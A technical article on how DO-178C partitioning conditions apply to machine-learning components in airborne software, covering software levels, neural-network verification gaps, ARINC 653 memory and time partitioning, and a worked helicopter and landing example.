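# Partitioning and isolation of machine-learning components in airborne software under DO-178C

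## Airborne software, machine learning and the reason for keeping components apart

Aviation authorities assess most of the software on civil aircraft against DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US standards body, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. DO-178C is not a regulation, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts it as one way of showing that software meets the rules. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that uses DO-178C for this purpose should satisfy every objective that applies to its software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its own guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D*.

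Many aircraft computers run several programs at once, some far more important to safety than others. Partitioning uses hardware and software to keep those programs from interfering with one another. Its inventors designed it for conventional software. DO-178C does not mention machine-learning components, which get their behaviour from being fitted to data and are usually neural networks whose training ends before flight.

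### From failure condition to software level

A safety assessment starts with the aircraft's functions. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. This effect is called the failure condition. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance for airliners and other transport-category aeroplanes, divides failure conditions into five classes. The least severe has no effect on safety. A minor failure condition might add slightly to the crew's workload, as a routine change of flight plan does. A major one significantly reduces safety margins. In a hazardous one, the crew may be too overloaded to do their jobs accurately, or a small number of other people may be seriously or fatally injured. A catastrophic one causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

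Failure conditions with more severe effects must be less probable. For a catastrophic failure condition, the target is an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can establish such a figure by counting failures in flight. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

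Software fits this scheme poorly. A pump's maker can measure how often it wears out, but a programming error is present from the time it is written and shows up whenever the right inputs arrive. Engineers can find such errors in simple systems by testing everything, but exhaustive testing of complex systems is impractical or impossible. The FAA accepts development assurance in its place, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the failure condition determines how rigorous that work must be.

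The software level is a letter from A to E that indicates this rigour. The system safety process uses the same letters for the development assurance level (DAL) of functions and items. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), an account of a Level A project, lists the objectives and test coverage for each letter. The table shows them beside the FAA's probability targets.

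| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | decision |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | statement |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ or less, with no analysis required | D | 26 | none |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | none |

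By this count of objectives, the largest step is between Levels D and C. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, although it requires more work and someone other than the author has to verify that many of its objectives are met. Level C has 36 more than Level D, and those 36 account for most of the difficulty of certifying machine learning.

### What the evidence consists of

DO-178C lets developers choose their development method but specifies the evidence they must produce, which forms a chain from the requirements to the finished program. High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write source code from them, and a compiler turns that code into the program that runs on the aircraft. Developers must record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, and must trace every piece of code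 back to the requirement that justifies it.

Testers write tests from the requirements. A requirement specifies an input or condition and the expected result, and the test compares that result with what the program does, for both normal-range and abnormal inputs.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and either of two pumps is running. Statement coverage needs only one test in which the valve opens, because that test runs the line that opens it. Decision coverage needs a second test in which the valve stays shut. Modified condition/decision coverage needs at least four tests, because they must show that the pressure and each of the two pumps can change the outcome on its own. The purpose is to find code that no requirements-based test has reached. Such code may point to a missing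 test or an incomplete requirement, or it may do something nobody asked for.

### Where a neural network fits badly

A single artificial neuron could estimate how heavy a helicopter is from engine power and rate of climb, both scaled from 0 to 1. It doubles the power, subtracts the climb rate and clamps the result to the range 0 to 1, so high power with little climb indicates a heavy aircraft. Three tests exercise all the code: full power with no climb, no power with full climb, and half of each. They give 1, 0 and 0.5. Swapping the two weights makes the neuron double the climb rate and subtract the power. The same three tests still run all the code and reach both limits, so coverage is still complete, but the first two outputs are now 0 and 1, which reverses the estimates for heavy and light aircraft.

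For one neuron, an engineer can work out the right answers by hand and would notice the swap at once. That safeguard weakens in a real network. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so the network estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, sampled twice a second over 25 time steps. The team assumed the safety assessment would give it Level C. The code is very simple by the standards of airborne code, with matrix multiplications in loops of fixed length, followed by clamps. But no known formula connects the parameters to the weight, and the team could not specify an expected output for a given input.

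They wrote statistical requirements instead. The average error had to stay below 3% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight. On 2,110 test samples not used in training, it was 1.9%, or 190 kilograms for a helicopter with a maximum takeoff weight of ten tonnes. Resampling those results gave 99% confidence that the average error is under 2%. This is respectable evidence about takeoffs in general, if flights in service resemble the test data, but it gives much less assurance about any one takeoff than a conventional requirement would.

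*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with neuron coverage on a range of networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in all of the networks but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. The paper proposed the share of neurons activated as a better measure of testing, and it does distinguish thin testing from thorough testing more clearly. However, on one of the paper's datasets the complete test set activated every neuron, so this measure can also reach 100% while the network still makes mistakes.

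Tracing also fails, because a training algorithm adjusts all the weights together until the errors shrink, and no individual weight implements a requirement. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, concluded that a trained network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for low-level requirements. They also found a way around this for low-criticality software at Level D. If developers treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the problematic objectives no longer apply, because at Level D DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements and does not require structural coverage. On their analysis, a Level D network can satisfy DO-178C without changes to the standard.

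DO-178C allows a developer to keep certain data, such as configuration tables, in a separate file that changes how a program behaves without changing the program itself. Researchers disagree about whether a network's weights can be kept this way above Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues ruled it out because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they considered impossible for a large network. Valot and colleagues did it with their small network. They capped the overall size of the weights and used a formal method that passes whole ranges of inputs through the network layer by layer to prove that no intermediate value can leave its allotted range. They can now retrain the network without redoing the evidence for the code. This only partly answers the objection, since the proof shows that the arithmetic will not overflow, and statistics are still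 needed to judge whether the estimate is good.

The industry has known about the mismatch for some time. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and set out what a new standard would need. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still describes a recurring conflict between machine learning, which repeatedly cycles through data and retraining, and a certification process that moves through documents and gates. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed proposed rules for machine learning, which at the time covered only components whose failure would be classed as minor or major.

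### From one computer per function to shared computers

For decades, the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system each had their own computer. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for the FAA and NASA, explains that this "federated" arrangement protected the functions from each other's faults almost by accident. They shared very little apart from the data they exchanged, so a fault in one was unlikely to spread to another.

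It was an expensive way to contain faults. A large airliner could carry as many as 50 processors for its major functions, each needing space, power, cooling and maintenance, and one faulty processor could ground the aircraft. Rushby argued that separation also reduced safety. Engine thrust and pitch affect each other, but the autothrottle managed one and the autopilot the other, and no higher-level system coordinated them. Engineers dealt with the resulting problems by adding more and more operating modes, and pilots lost track of which mode they were in.

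The alternative, integrated modular avionics, puts several functions on one shared computer system, which removes the natural barrier between them. A faulty function might monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to equipment that another function controls. Rushby thought it almost impossible for a function to protect itself, because any defence would have to run on the computer that the fault was corrupting. The shared system therefore has to supply the protection, and he proposed that it should contain faults as well as separate computers had done. Hardware failures need a different remedy, which is to run copies of a function on several processors, because a function with its own processor would be just as exposed to them.

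Losing the barrier also undermines the safety assessment. The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If one error on a shared computer can bring down two functions, the applicant can no longer multiply their separate failure probabilities to argue that losing both is improbable.

Partitioning also has a strong economic motive. Without it, a fault in a minor program could disrupt a critical one, so the minor program has to meet the critical one's level. A component that would have to meet 26 objectives on its own must then meet 71 if it shares a computer with Level A software. Rushby pointed out that this discourages manufacturers from adding useful extras, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot. With partitioning, each component can keep the level its own failure conditions require, provided the developer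 meets DO-178C's conditions for partitioning.

For conventional software, a higher software level means more work and costs more. For a neural network, it may mean that there is no accepted route to approval, because any level above D adds tracing and coverage objectives that networks either fail or meet without this proving much. In practice, a machine-learning component on a shared computer therefore needs a partition that gives it its own memory, input/output and processor time, and prevents it and the other components from accessing each other's.

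### Disturbance and wrong output

Any such component then raises two questions: whether it can disturb neighbouring components, and what happens when it sends them a wrong output through a permitted channel.

The helicopter weight estimator could raise either. Its time allowance is one millisecond. If it overran and took time from a flight-control program, or slowed that program by crowding the memory they share, that would be interference, meaning an effect on another partition outside the permitted channels (the routes configured for sending data between partitions). Partitioning exists to prevent interference, and for this purpose it matters little whether the partition contains a neural network or conventional code.

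Suppose that the estimator finishes on time, stays within its own memory and reports eight tonnes to a terrain-warning function on a helicopter that weighs ten. The partitioning has worked, but the warning function has the wrong weight. Rushby noted that designers can build functions to detect and tolerate a faulty source of data, but the receiving function then needs some way to recognise the fault. Valot and colleagues specify a check that marks the estimate invalid when the inputs fall outside the ranges for which they designed the network, but it would not catch a bad estimate from ordinary inputs. A test for absurd values would not help either, because the network's final clamp keeps every estimate between the helicopter's empty weight and its maximum takeoff weight.

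## What DO-178C requires of partitioned software

Section 2.4.1 of DO-178C sets five conditions for partitioning. Two protect memory and processor time, one deals with hardware failures, and two cover the software and hardware that do the partitioning. None is specific to machine learning, so a neural network has to meet them like any other program.

### When the conditions apply

DO-178C does not require partitioning, but under section 2.3 "only partitioned software components can be assigned individual software levels" (quoted in Nordhoff and Blasum, 2017, *Ease Standard Compliance by Technical Means via MILS*). An applicant who wants to keep a network at Level D beside a Level A function therefore has to partition them and meet the conditions in section 2.4.1.

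DO-178C is optional, but the FAA expects an applicant who chooses it to follow it in all applicable respects. Such an applicant can't claim a lower software level without meeting the conditions that justify it. EASA allows alternatives to DO-178C, provided they give an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves them for the product.

DO-178C distinguishes between objectives, which applicants must satisfy, and activities, which are ways of satisfying them. According to an FAA report that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, applicants may propose other activities if the certification authority approves. The five conditions are not on the list of objectives. They bind applicants mainly through objective 13 in Table A-4, which Nordhoff and Blasum quote as "software partitioning integrity is confirmed". This objective applies at Levels A to D, and at Level A someone other than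 the developer must confirm the integrity. It is also the only objective for verifying the software design that applies at Level D, so the developers of a Level D network must verify its partition even if they leave its internal design unverified.

DO-178C does not mention machine learning because of the instructions given to its committee. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that the committee had to keep the document independent of any particular technology and update it "without raising the bar". The committee put guidance on particular techniques into three supplements, on model-based development, object-oriented technology and formal methods. A later supplement could cover another technique without changes to the main document.

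### Memory and input/output

Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022), in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors*, give the first three conditions in the same words as Nordhoff and Blasum. One is that a component must not "contaminate" another partitioned component's "code, input/output (I/O), or data storage areas".

A routine change to a network could break this condition. Suppose one layer passes 64 numbers to the next, at four bytes each, and the program reserves a 256-byte buffer for them. Engineers later retrain the network with a wider layer of 96 numbers and load the new weights, but forget to enlarge the buffer. The program now writes 384 bytes, and the last 128 overwrite the memory after the buffer. If that memory holds another partition's data, the network has contaminated it.

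DO-178C doesn't prescribe a defence. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) describes the usual one in commercial operating systems that follow ARINC 653, a standard interface for partitioned avionics software. Each partition gets its own set of memory addresses, and engineers fix its share of common resources when they build the system. None of the network's addresses map to its neighbour's memory, so the 128 extra bytes either damage the network's own data or fall on an address that maps to no memory, where the processor blocks the write. Some systems rebuild these address sets while applications are running, which makes the protection considerably harder to verify.

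The condition covers writing but not reading. Cesarano and colleagues point out that a component that reads another's memory without authorisation hasn't contaminated anything. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, does count unauthorised reading as a fault. DO-178C is concerned with safety, so secrecy matters less, but a network that read another component's variables directly would depend on data from outside the permitted channels. Engineers could then change that component without realising that they had also changed the network's inputs. In practice the gap is small, because the mechanisms that control writing usually control reading too.

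### Processor time

A component may use "shared processor resources only during its scheduled period of execution". Some networks meet this requirement easily. The helicopter weight estimator, for example, runs loops of fixed length, so the amount of calculation doesn't depend on its inputs. But an object detector may process each candidate object in a camera image separately and take longer when there are more of them.

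Suppose such a detector has 20 milliseconds in each cycle, and needs 12 over open country but 26 over a crowded airport. Over the airport, if nothing stops it, it takes six milliseconds from the next partition, which might be running a flight-control function. A scheduler that enforces the condition cuts the detector off at 20 milliseconds. This protects the next partition but leaves the detector without a finished result for that cycle, and any function that relies on the result has to detect that it is missing or old. The detector can't make up the time in a slot that another partition has left idle, because that slot is outside its scheduled period.

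The wording is less clear about effects that last beyond a partition's time slot. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A detector with several megabytes of weights can fill the cache, so the next partition has to fetch its data from slower main memory and runs late, even though the detector stopped on time. This breaks the condition if the detector is still consuming a "processor resource" while its data remains in the cache, but the text doesn't specify whether it is.

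The two conditions leave a similar gap for input/output. A network that floods a shared data bus with images could delay a neighbour's messages without altering them or running outside its time slot. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) reports that most partitioned avionics systems divide up memory, schedule processor time and ration input/output by bandwidth. The literal wording of the two conditions does not require this rationing.

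Other rules are more explicit than 2.4.1. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also forbids one element from making another malfunction by locking a resource that both need. The requirements in *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* limit each partition to its allocation of every shared resource. They also limit its execution time on each processor core, whatever the other partitions are doing. A neural network that deprived other partitions of the resources they need would clearly break those rules, while under 2.4.1 the applicant and the authority might have to argue about whether it complied.

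### Failures of hardware that one component uses

According to 2.4.1, "failures of hardware unique to a partitioned software component" should not harm other partitioned components. A vision network may well have its own hardware, such as a camera. If the camera's electronics fail, they could send the processor a constant stream of interrupts, which are signals that make it stop its current work and respond to a device. If the processor handles these interrupts during every partition's slot, all the partitions lose processing time. The designers could prevent this by making the processor ignore the camera's interrupts outside the network's slot.

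This condition doesn't cover failures of shared hardware such as the processor itself, for which critical functions still need copies on other processors.

### The software and hardware that do the partitioning

Partitioning software must have a software level at least as high as that of any component it separates. If a Level D neural network shares a processor with a Level A function, the separation kernel (the small operating-system core that enforces the partitions) must therefore be Level A.

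A machine-learning component could break this condition through its supporting software. For example, the network might run on a graphics processor whose commercial off-the-shelf driver has none of the evidence DO-178C requires. If engineers install the driver in the kernel, it has kernel privileges and can change the boundaries between partitions. The driver is then part of the software that provides partitioning, so it needs Level A evidence itself.

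One remedy is to keep such code out of the kernel. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* compares a conventional operating system that serves all partitions with a small kernel that leaves each partition to run its own operating-system services. The second design requires less trusted software, because a fault in one partition's services can't by itself damage the other partitions. A graphics driver in the network's own partition would be easier to accept for the same reason, provided it couldn't bypass the kernel.

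Nordhoff and Blasum, who worked for SYSGO, a supplier of separation kernels, argue that buying a kernel moves the work of proving separation from the system's developer to the kernel's vendor, who can do it once for many customers. But the developer still has to configure the kernel correctly. Even a perfect kernel will let the network write to a flight-control function's memory if the configuration gives it write access.

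The last condition is that the system safety assessment has to ensure that the partitioning hardware doesn't reduce safety. This hardware normally includes a memory management unit, which checks the addresses a program uses, and a timer that ends each partition's time slot.

Many chips built to accelerate neural networks read and write main memory directly, bypassing the checks in the processor's memory management unit. An accelerator given a wrong address could therefore overwrite flight-control data even while that unit worked correctly. A safety assessment that covered the unit but not the accelerator's route to memory could miss this failure. Designers can add an IOMMU, a separate unit that checks memory accesses by devices, but the assessment would have to cover it too because it is also hardware that provides partitioning.

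Most of the conditions specify a result but not how to achieve it. Cesarano and colleagues observe that safety standards of this kind mention few or no partitioning mechanisms, so the product's developer normally sets the detailed requirements. This is partly an advantage for machine learning, because an applicant can adapt the protection to unusual hardware without requesting a change to the standard. However, the evidence then depends heavily on whether the applicant has thought of every way one component could affect another.

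### What changed from DO-178B

DO-178B, the previous version, had set similar conditions since 1992. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the engineers who review applicants' evidence, records that the committee moved the partitioning section, rewrote most of it and turned it into a list. The new text also covers components on separate hardware, which extends the analysis to arrangements such as multicore processors. The FAA still concluded that the changes added no new requirements and gave its engineers no extra work.

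Two smaller edits to section 6.3.3, on reviewing the software architecture, have more practical effect. DO-178B required reviewers to ensure that partitioning breaches "are prevented or isolated". The committee deleted "or isolated". Pothon explains that these words made a breach seem acceptable as long as it was contained afterwards, when the purpose of partitioning is to prevent breaches. The change corrected an error identified in an earlier supporting document.

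In the case of the widened network layer, a developer might have argued under the old wording that a periodic check would find the damaged data and restart the affected partition. That argument no longer works, because the design has to prevent the network from overwriting its neighbour's memory. A restart can still be a useful extra defence. Pothon also considers it essential to identify the conditions in which the partitioning mechanism could fail, and then to revise the mechanism or work around the problem.

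The other edit concerns data passed between components of different software levels. When a component interfaces with one of a lower level, reviewers must now confirm that the higher-level component has "appropriate protection mechanisms in place to protect itself" from erroneous inputs. The FAA tells its engineers to check that the developer's architecture review covers this and to evaluate whether the mechanism is adequate. It rates the effect of this edit on their work as moderate and the effect of the whole rewrite of 2.4.1 as limited.

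### Interference and wrong data

Avionics applications routinely cooperate, so partitioning can't separate them completely (Di Vito, 1999). Di Vito's formal model, presented in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, is intended to prove that applications don't interfere unintentionally while still allowing controlled communication between them.

Rushby judges partitioning against a system in which each function has its own computer and dedicated lines connect the computers. Those lines can also carry wrong values. A navigation function on its own computer can send a bad position to the autopilot, so sharing one computer does not make this problem worse. Wrong data on a permitted channel is therefore not interference, and delivering it is not a failure of partitioning.

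Rushby also records a different benchmark, proposed by the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, under which software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. This is practical to test, because testers can run an application beside empty partitions and see whether it behaves as before. But the benchmark can't hold literally for a function that uses another's output, since a change in that output may rightly change the function's behaviour. It therefore needs an exception for permitted channels, which would also cover a neural network's wrong answers.

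A paper by the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators' software specialists, describes the remaining risk better by distinguishing strict protection from safe protection. As Rushby summarises it, a component is strictly protected from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and safely protected if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. An autopilot that takes its position from a network can't be strictly protected from the network, but it can be safely protected, provided it stays safe whatever position the network sends. Separating the autopilot's memory and processor time from the network's doesn't help establish this, because it depends on how the autopilot is designed.

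### A plausible but wrong position

Suppose an aircraft is landing automatically. A Level D network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline, and a Level A function steers by that estimate. The aircraft is on the centreline, but markings beside the runway cause an error in the estimate that grows by two metres a second. After 20 seconds, the estimate places the aircraft 40 metres to the right of the centreline. The runway's edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline, so if the Level A function corrects for the full 40 metres, it steers the aircraft off the runway.

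The network has not contaminated anything, because it wrote only to its own memory and sent its estimate through a permitted channel. It also finished within its time slot. The camera is working, and the Level A kernel delivered the estimate unaltered on hardware that passed its safety assessment. The system meets all five conditions, so a reviewer could truthfully confirm its partitioning integrity even though the aircraft is heading toward the grass.

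Other parts of DO-178C deal with the interface but might not catch the error. Developers have to consistently define the data that passes between components, which should prevent one from sending feet when the other expects metres. Robustness tests check the response to abnormal inputs, but 40 metres is a normal offset for an aircraft that is off course. The Level A function may even meet all its requirements. The FAA report notes more generally that software can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements don't properly reflect what the system needs.

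The hardware-failure condition wouldn't apply here, because the camera is working properly and the network has misread the scene. Read literally, the condition could apply if a cracked lens had caused the same 40-metre error, since its wording covers any "adverse effects" on other components.

The new sentence in 6.3.3 does apply. It requires the applicant to show that the Level A function has appropriate protection against erroneous estimates from the Level D network. DO-178C doesn't define "appropriate", and the sentence doesn't specify how large an error may get through, how long detection may take, or what the function should do after detecting one.

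This leaves open the choice of protection mechanism, and of three possible checks, only the last would detect this error. The Level A function could reject any offset greater than 200 metres, which would catch absurd values but accept one of 40 metres. It could reject any estimate that changes by more than five metres a second, but this error grows by only two metres a second. It could also compare the estimate with a separate radio guidance signal and reject a difference of more than ten metres. If the radio signal is accurate, this comparison would detect the error after five seconds.

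The aircraft may move several metres towards the runway's edge before the comparison rejects the estimate. A tighter threshold would reject a bad estimate sooner but might also reject good ones whenever the radio signal is slightly off. The designer must also decide what the function does after a rejection, such as steering by the radio signal or abandoning the landing. DO-178C describes dissimilar software (2.4.2), in which separately developed versions perform the same function, and safety monitoring (2.4.3). The FAA records no change to either section from DO-178B, and the new sentence in 6.3.3 doesn't require an applicant to use either technique.

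The system safety assessment has to supply the missing criteria. According to the FAA report, the reasoning in DO-178C depends on an effective safety process. Software developers have to give the safety engineers a description of the architecture, the software's accuracy and timing, and any limitations on its use. They also have to report derived requirements, which arise during development and don't come directly from the system's requirements. A ten-metre comparison that the developers had added themselves would be a derived requirement. The safety engineers could then judge whether ten metres and five seconds are good enough for this aircraft and runway.

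They would also have to question the network's software level. If a wrong estimate could cause the Level A function to take the aircraft off the runway, the network can contribute to a failure condition that may be catastrophic, so Level D is too low. Level D is justified only if the function's protection, or something else in the aircraft, keeps the effect of any wrong estimate minor. Partitioning allows the network to have its own software level, but how low that level can be depends on how a wrong estimate would affect the aircraft.

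## A helicopter computer that shares one processor between software levels

DO-178C's conditions specify results and leave engineers to find mechanisms that achieve them. In the late 1990s, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR did this under the earlier DO-178B for a helicopter computer with a single processor. *Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) describes the system, which was certified as part of the helicopter's avionics. The system contained no machine learning, but a neural network on a shared processor would need the same kinds of protection.

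The computer managed the equipment in the helicopter's flight display system and all the data that passed through it. Corruption of some of those data could be catastrophic, so the components that handled them had to be Level A. The other components were Level B or Level E.

### Why the designers partitioned

With partitioning, engineers could add maintenance or debugging features to the less critical components at a lower level than Level A. NLR could have developed everything to Level A instead, and Keuning concedes that this might have taken less effort at first because those components were fairly small. But every later change to them would also have needed Level A evidence.

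Partitioning was nearly too slow to use. The design needed a processor with protection modes and a memory management unit, and the computer's Intel 386EX already had both. The chip could protect memory by segmentation or paging. Segmentation, which divides memory into blocks of varying length, added up to 50% to execution time. Paging, which divides memory into equal blocks of 4 kilobytes, added well under 5%, so NLR chose it. Everything in one page gets the same protection, which could have been a problem for the computer's small special-purpose memories, but NLR checked how the application used them and found no serious difficulty.

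### Protection modes and an illegal write

The processor has two modes. Supervisor mode allows every instruction, while user mode blocks those that change memory protection, timers or the mode itself. Only the kernel runs in supervisor mode, so an application can't remove its own restrictions.

NLR's kernel gave each software level in use an execution environment with its own memory permissions. Code could read data of any level but write only to data of its own level.

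Suppose that a Level E maintenance routine, running on the ground, tries to write to address 20,500, which holds a Level A altitude. The memory management unit works in pages of 4,096 bytes, so this address is byte 20 of page 5. The unit checks the Level E permissions for page 5, which allow the routine to read the page but not write to it, and blocks the write. The processor then switches to supervisor mode and jumps to the kernel, which determines what happens to the routine.

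The tables of permissions are therefore as critical as the software they protect. In *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a research report for the FAA, Krodel (2004) advises against changing the tables once the applications have started and recommends a separate tool to check them for errors such as overlapping memory areas. Hardware faults can also corrupt them. On the PowerPC processors that Krodel studied, some of the registers that hold this information have no parity bits, so the processor wouldn't detect the error if radiation flipped a bit and moved a boundary.

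### Calls and data between software levels

When a component in NLR's design needed to run code of another level, it had to call the kernel through an entry point known as a call gate. The kernel saved the caller's state, switched to the other level's permissions, ran the requested code and then restored the caller's state. A component could never call code of a higher level.

NLR added a stricter rule for this helicopter, under which only Level A code could start such a call. Level E software was not allowed to run in flight, and the rule prevented a Level A component from calling a Level B component that then called a Level E one.

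The kernel allowed software to read data from a lower software level, so NLR's engineers had to verify that invalid data from Levels B and E could not lead to an uncontrolled failure. They would have had to do the same for data from a neural network.

### What it cost

Developing the partitioning took about 1% of the project's total effort. The partitioning used about 1% of the processor's capacity and added roughly 20 kilobytes each to the 496 kilobytes of read-only memory and the 512 kilobytes of working memory, or about 4% of each. Keuning writes that savings in verification easily made up for the effort, especially when the application changed, but gives no figure for the savings.

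These figures come from one developer's small system, but they show that memory protection on a single processor can add little overhead. Protecting a neural network with megabytes of weights might add more, particularly if the kernel had to clear cached data whenever it switched partitions.

### ARINC 653 as a common interface

NLR built its kernel for one application and organised its protection mainly by software level. Keuning describes no fixed timetable, no control of devices that write directly to memory and no way to restart a failed component. Without a timetable, memory protection alone would not stop a neural network from running too long.

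The ARINC 653 standard covers timetables and restarts, and gives applications from different suppliers a common way to use them. Its first version appeared in 1997, before Keuning's paper, which mentions compliance as a possible extension. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) traces the standard's interface to Honeywell's operating system for the Boeing 777.

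Under ARINC 653, applications run in partitions and use standard calls to request services from the operating system. The company that integrates the system writes configuration tables that fix each partition's memory, processor time, communication channels and responses to errors. The standard assumes hardware much like NLR's, with a clock for sharing the processor and a way for the operating system to take control when an application attempts an invalid operation.

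According to Blasum's *Partitioning in Safety and Security*, the standard requires the system, "at a minimum", to block writes outside a partition's own memory areas. The kernel's memory also needs protection, because an application that kept creating threads could use up the space where the kernel records them and leave none for other partitions. Blasum's remedy is to give each partition a fixed quota of kernel memory.

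### Devices and direct memory access

A program usually controls a device by reading and writing memory addresses assigned to it, so the memory management unit can also restrict access to devices. If only the neural network's partition can access the camera's addresses, no other partition can send the camera a command. Many systems also keep a table of which partitions may use which devices.

The software that operates a device, called its driver, can go in several places. Krodel explains that a driver inside a partition can use the device only while that partition runs, and has to poll it, or check it for new data. ARINC 653 recommends polling because an interrupt can arrive at any moment and take time from whichever partition is running. A driver in the kernel can respond faster, but a busy device may then delay partitions that don't use it.

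Sharing a device makes restarts harder. When the network's partition restarts, it can reset the camera if only the network uses it. If a display also uses the camera, the reset could interrupt the display.

Direct memory access lets a device or a separate controller copy data without using the processor. An IOMMU can limit which addresses the copy can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the copy finishes on time. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, points out that a partition can start a copy that continues after its time slot ends and slows the next partition's access to memory. Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan (2008), engineers at GE Aviation, warned that direct memory access, interrupts and input/output can violate both time and memory partitioning. The operating system therefore has to stop these copies when the slot ends, or the designers have to ensure that they finish by then.

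### The timetable and its timer

Under ARINC 653, the kernel runs partitions in a fixed sequence, called the major time frame, which repeats while the computer runs. A partition may have more than one slot in each frame. Before each slot, the kernel sets a timer for the slot's length and starts the partition in user mode. When the timer expires, it interrupts the processor, which returns to supervisor mode and runs the kernel. The kernel saves the partition's registers so that the partition can later continue from the same instruction, then loads the next partition's registers and memory permissions.

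A partition can't postpone the interrupt, because only software in supervisor mode can change the timer. The kernel can delay it slightly by ignoring interrupts while it updates its records. Engineers must therefore find the longest time any kernel operation can take and allow for it in the timetable.

The timer doesn't control what a partition leaves in the processor's cache, and this can delay the next partition. DO-178C's wording leaves it arguable whether such a delay violates partitioning, but Krodel considers it a clear violation if the delay makes the next partition miss its deadline. The kernel can empty the cache at every switch, which makes timing more predictable but takes time from each slot. Designers can instead allow time in every slot for the worst-case delay, or turn the cache off and accept a much slower computer.

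### Message ports

Partitions send each other data through ports, and the configuration table lists which ports the system connects. Suppose a neural network sends its estimate of the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline to a flight-control partition. The network's program calls the operating system to send the message. Its kernel checks that the table permits this channel, copies the message out of the network's memory, and later copies it into the flight-control partition's memory, so neither partition needs access to the other's memory. If the table doesn't permit the channel, the kernel rejects the request and logs an error.

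A queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver reads them, which suits commands that must not get lost. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits the centreline estimate because flight control has no use for old positions. However, if the network stops sending, the last message stays in the port and flight control can go on reading it indefinitely.

Copying is slow for large messages such as camera images. The kernel can instead leave the image in place and change the memory permissions at each partition switch, so that the camera's partition can write to that area during its slot and the network has read-only access during its own. Krodel warns that this needs careful scrutiny, because the system then changes its memory protection while running.

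### An illustrative 50-millisecond frame

The following example timetable is invented and ignores the time the kernel takes to switch partitions. The network reads a new camera image at the start of each slot and normally processes it in 12 milliseconds, but one image takes 22.

| Slot (ms) | Partition | What happens in the frame with the slow image |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Flight control | Runs normally, using the network's answer from the previous frame |
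| 10–25 | Neural network | Works for 15 ms, then stops with 7 ms of work left |
| 25–35 | Flight control | Starts on time but finds no new answer |
| 35–45 | Display | Runs normally |
| 45–50 | Spare | Stays idle |

The timetable has prevented interference, so flight control and the display get all their time exactly when scheduled. The network can't use the spare five milliseconds. Krodel mentions a proposal to let background processes use idle time, but only for work that would not affect safety if it never ran.

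Flight control still has a problem. When its second slot starts at 25 milliseconds, the port holds the previous frame's answer, which looks the same as a new one. The network took the image for that answer 40 milliseconds before this frame began, so the image is now 65 milliseconds old instead of the normal 15.

In its next slot, from 60 to 75 milliseconds, the network can either finish the slow image or abandon it and take a new one. The next table shows the age of the image used for the latest answer at the start of each flight-control slot. In the third column, the network finishes the slow image and waits for its following slot before taking another.

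| Flight control starts at (ms) | Normal age (ms) | Slow image finished (ms) | Slow image abandoned (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| 50 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| 75 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| 100 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| 125 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

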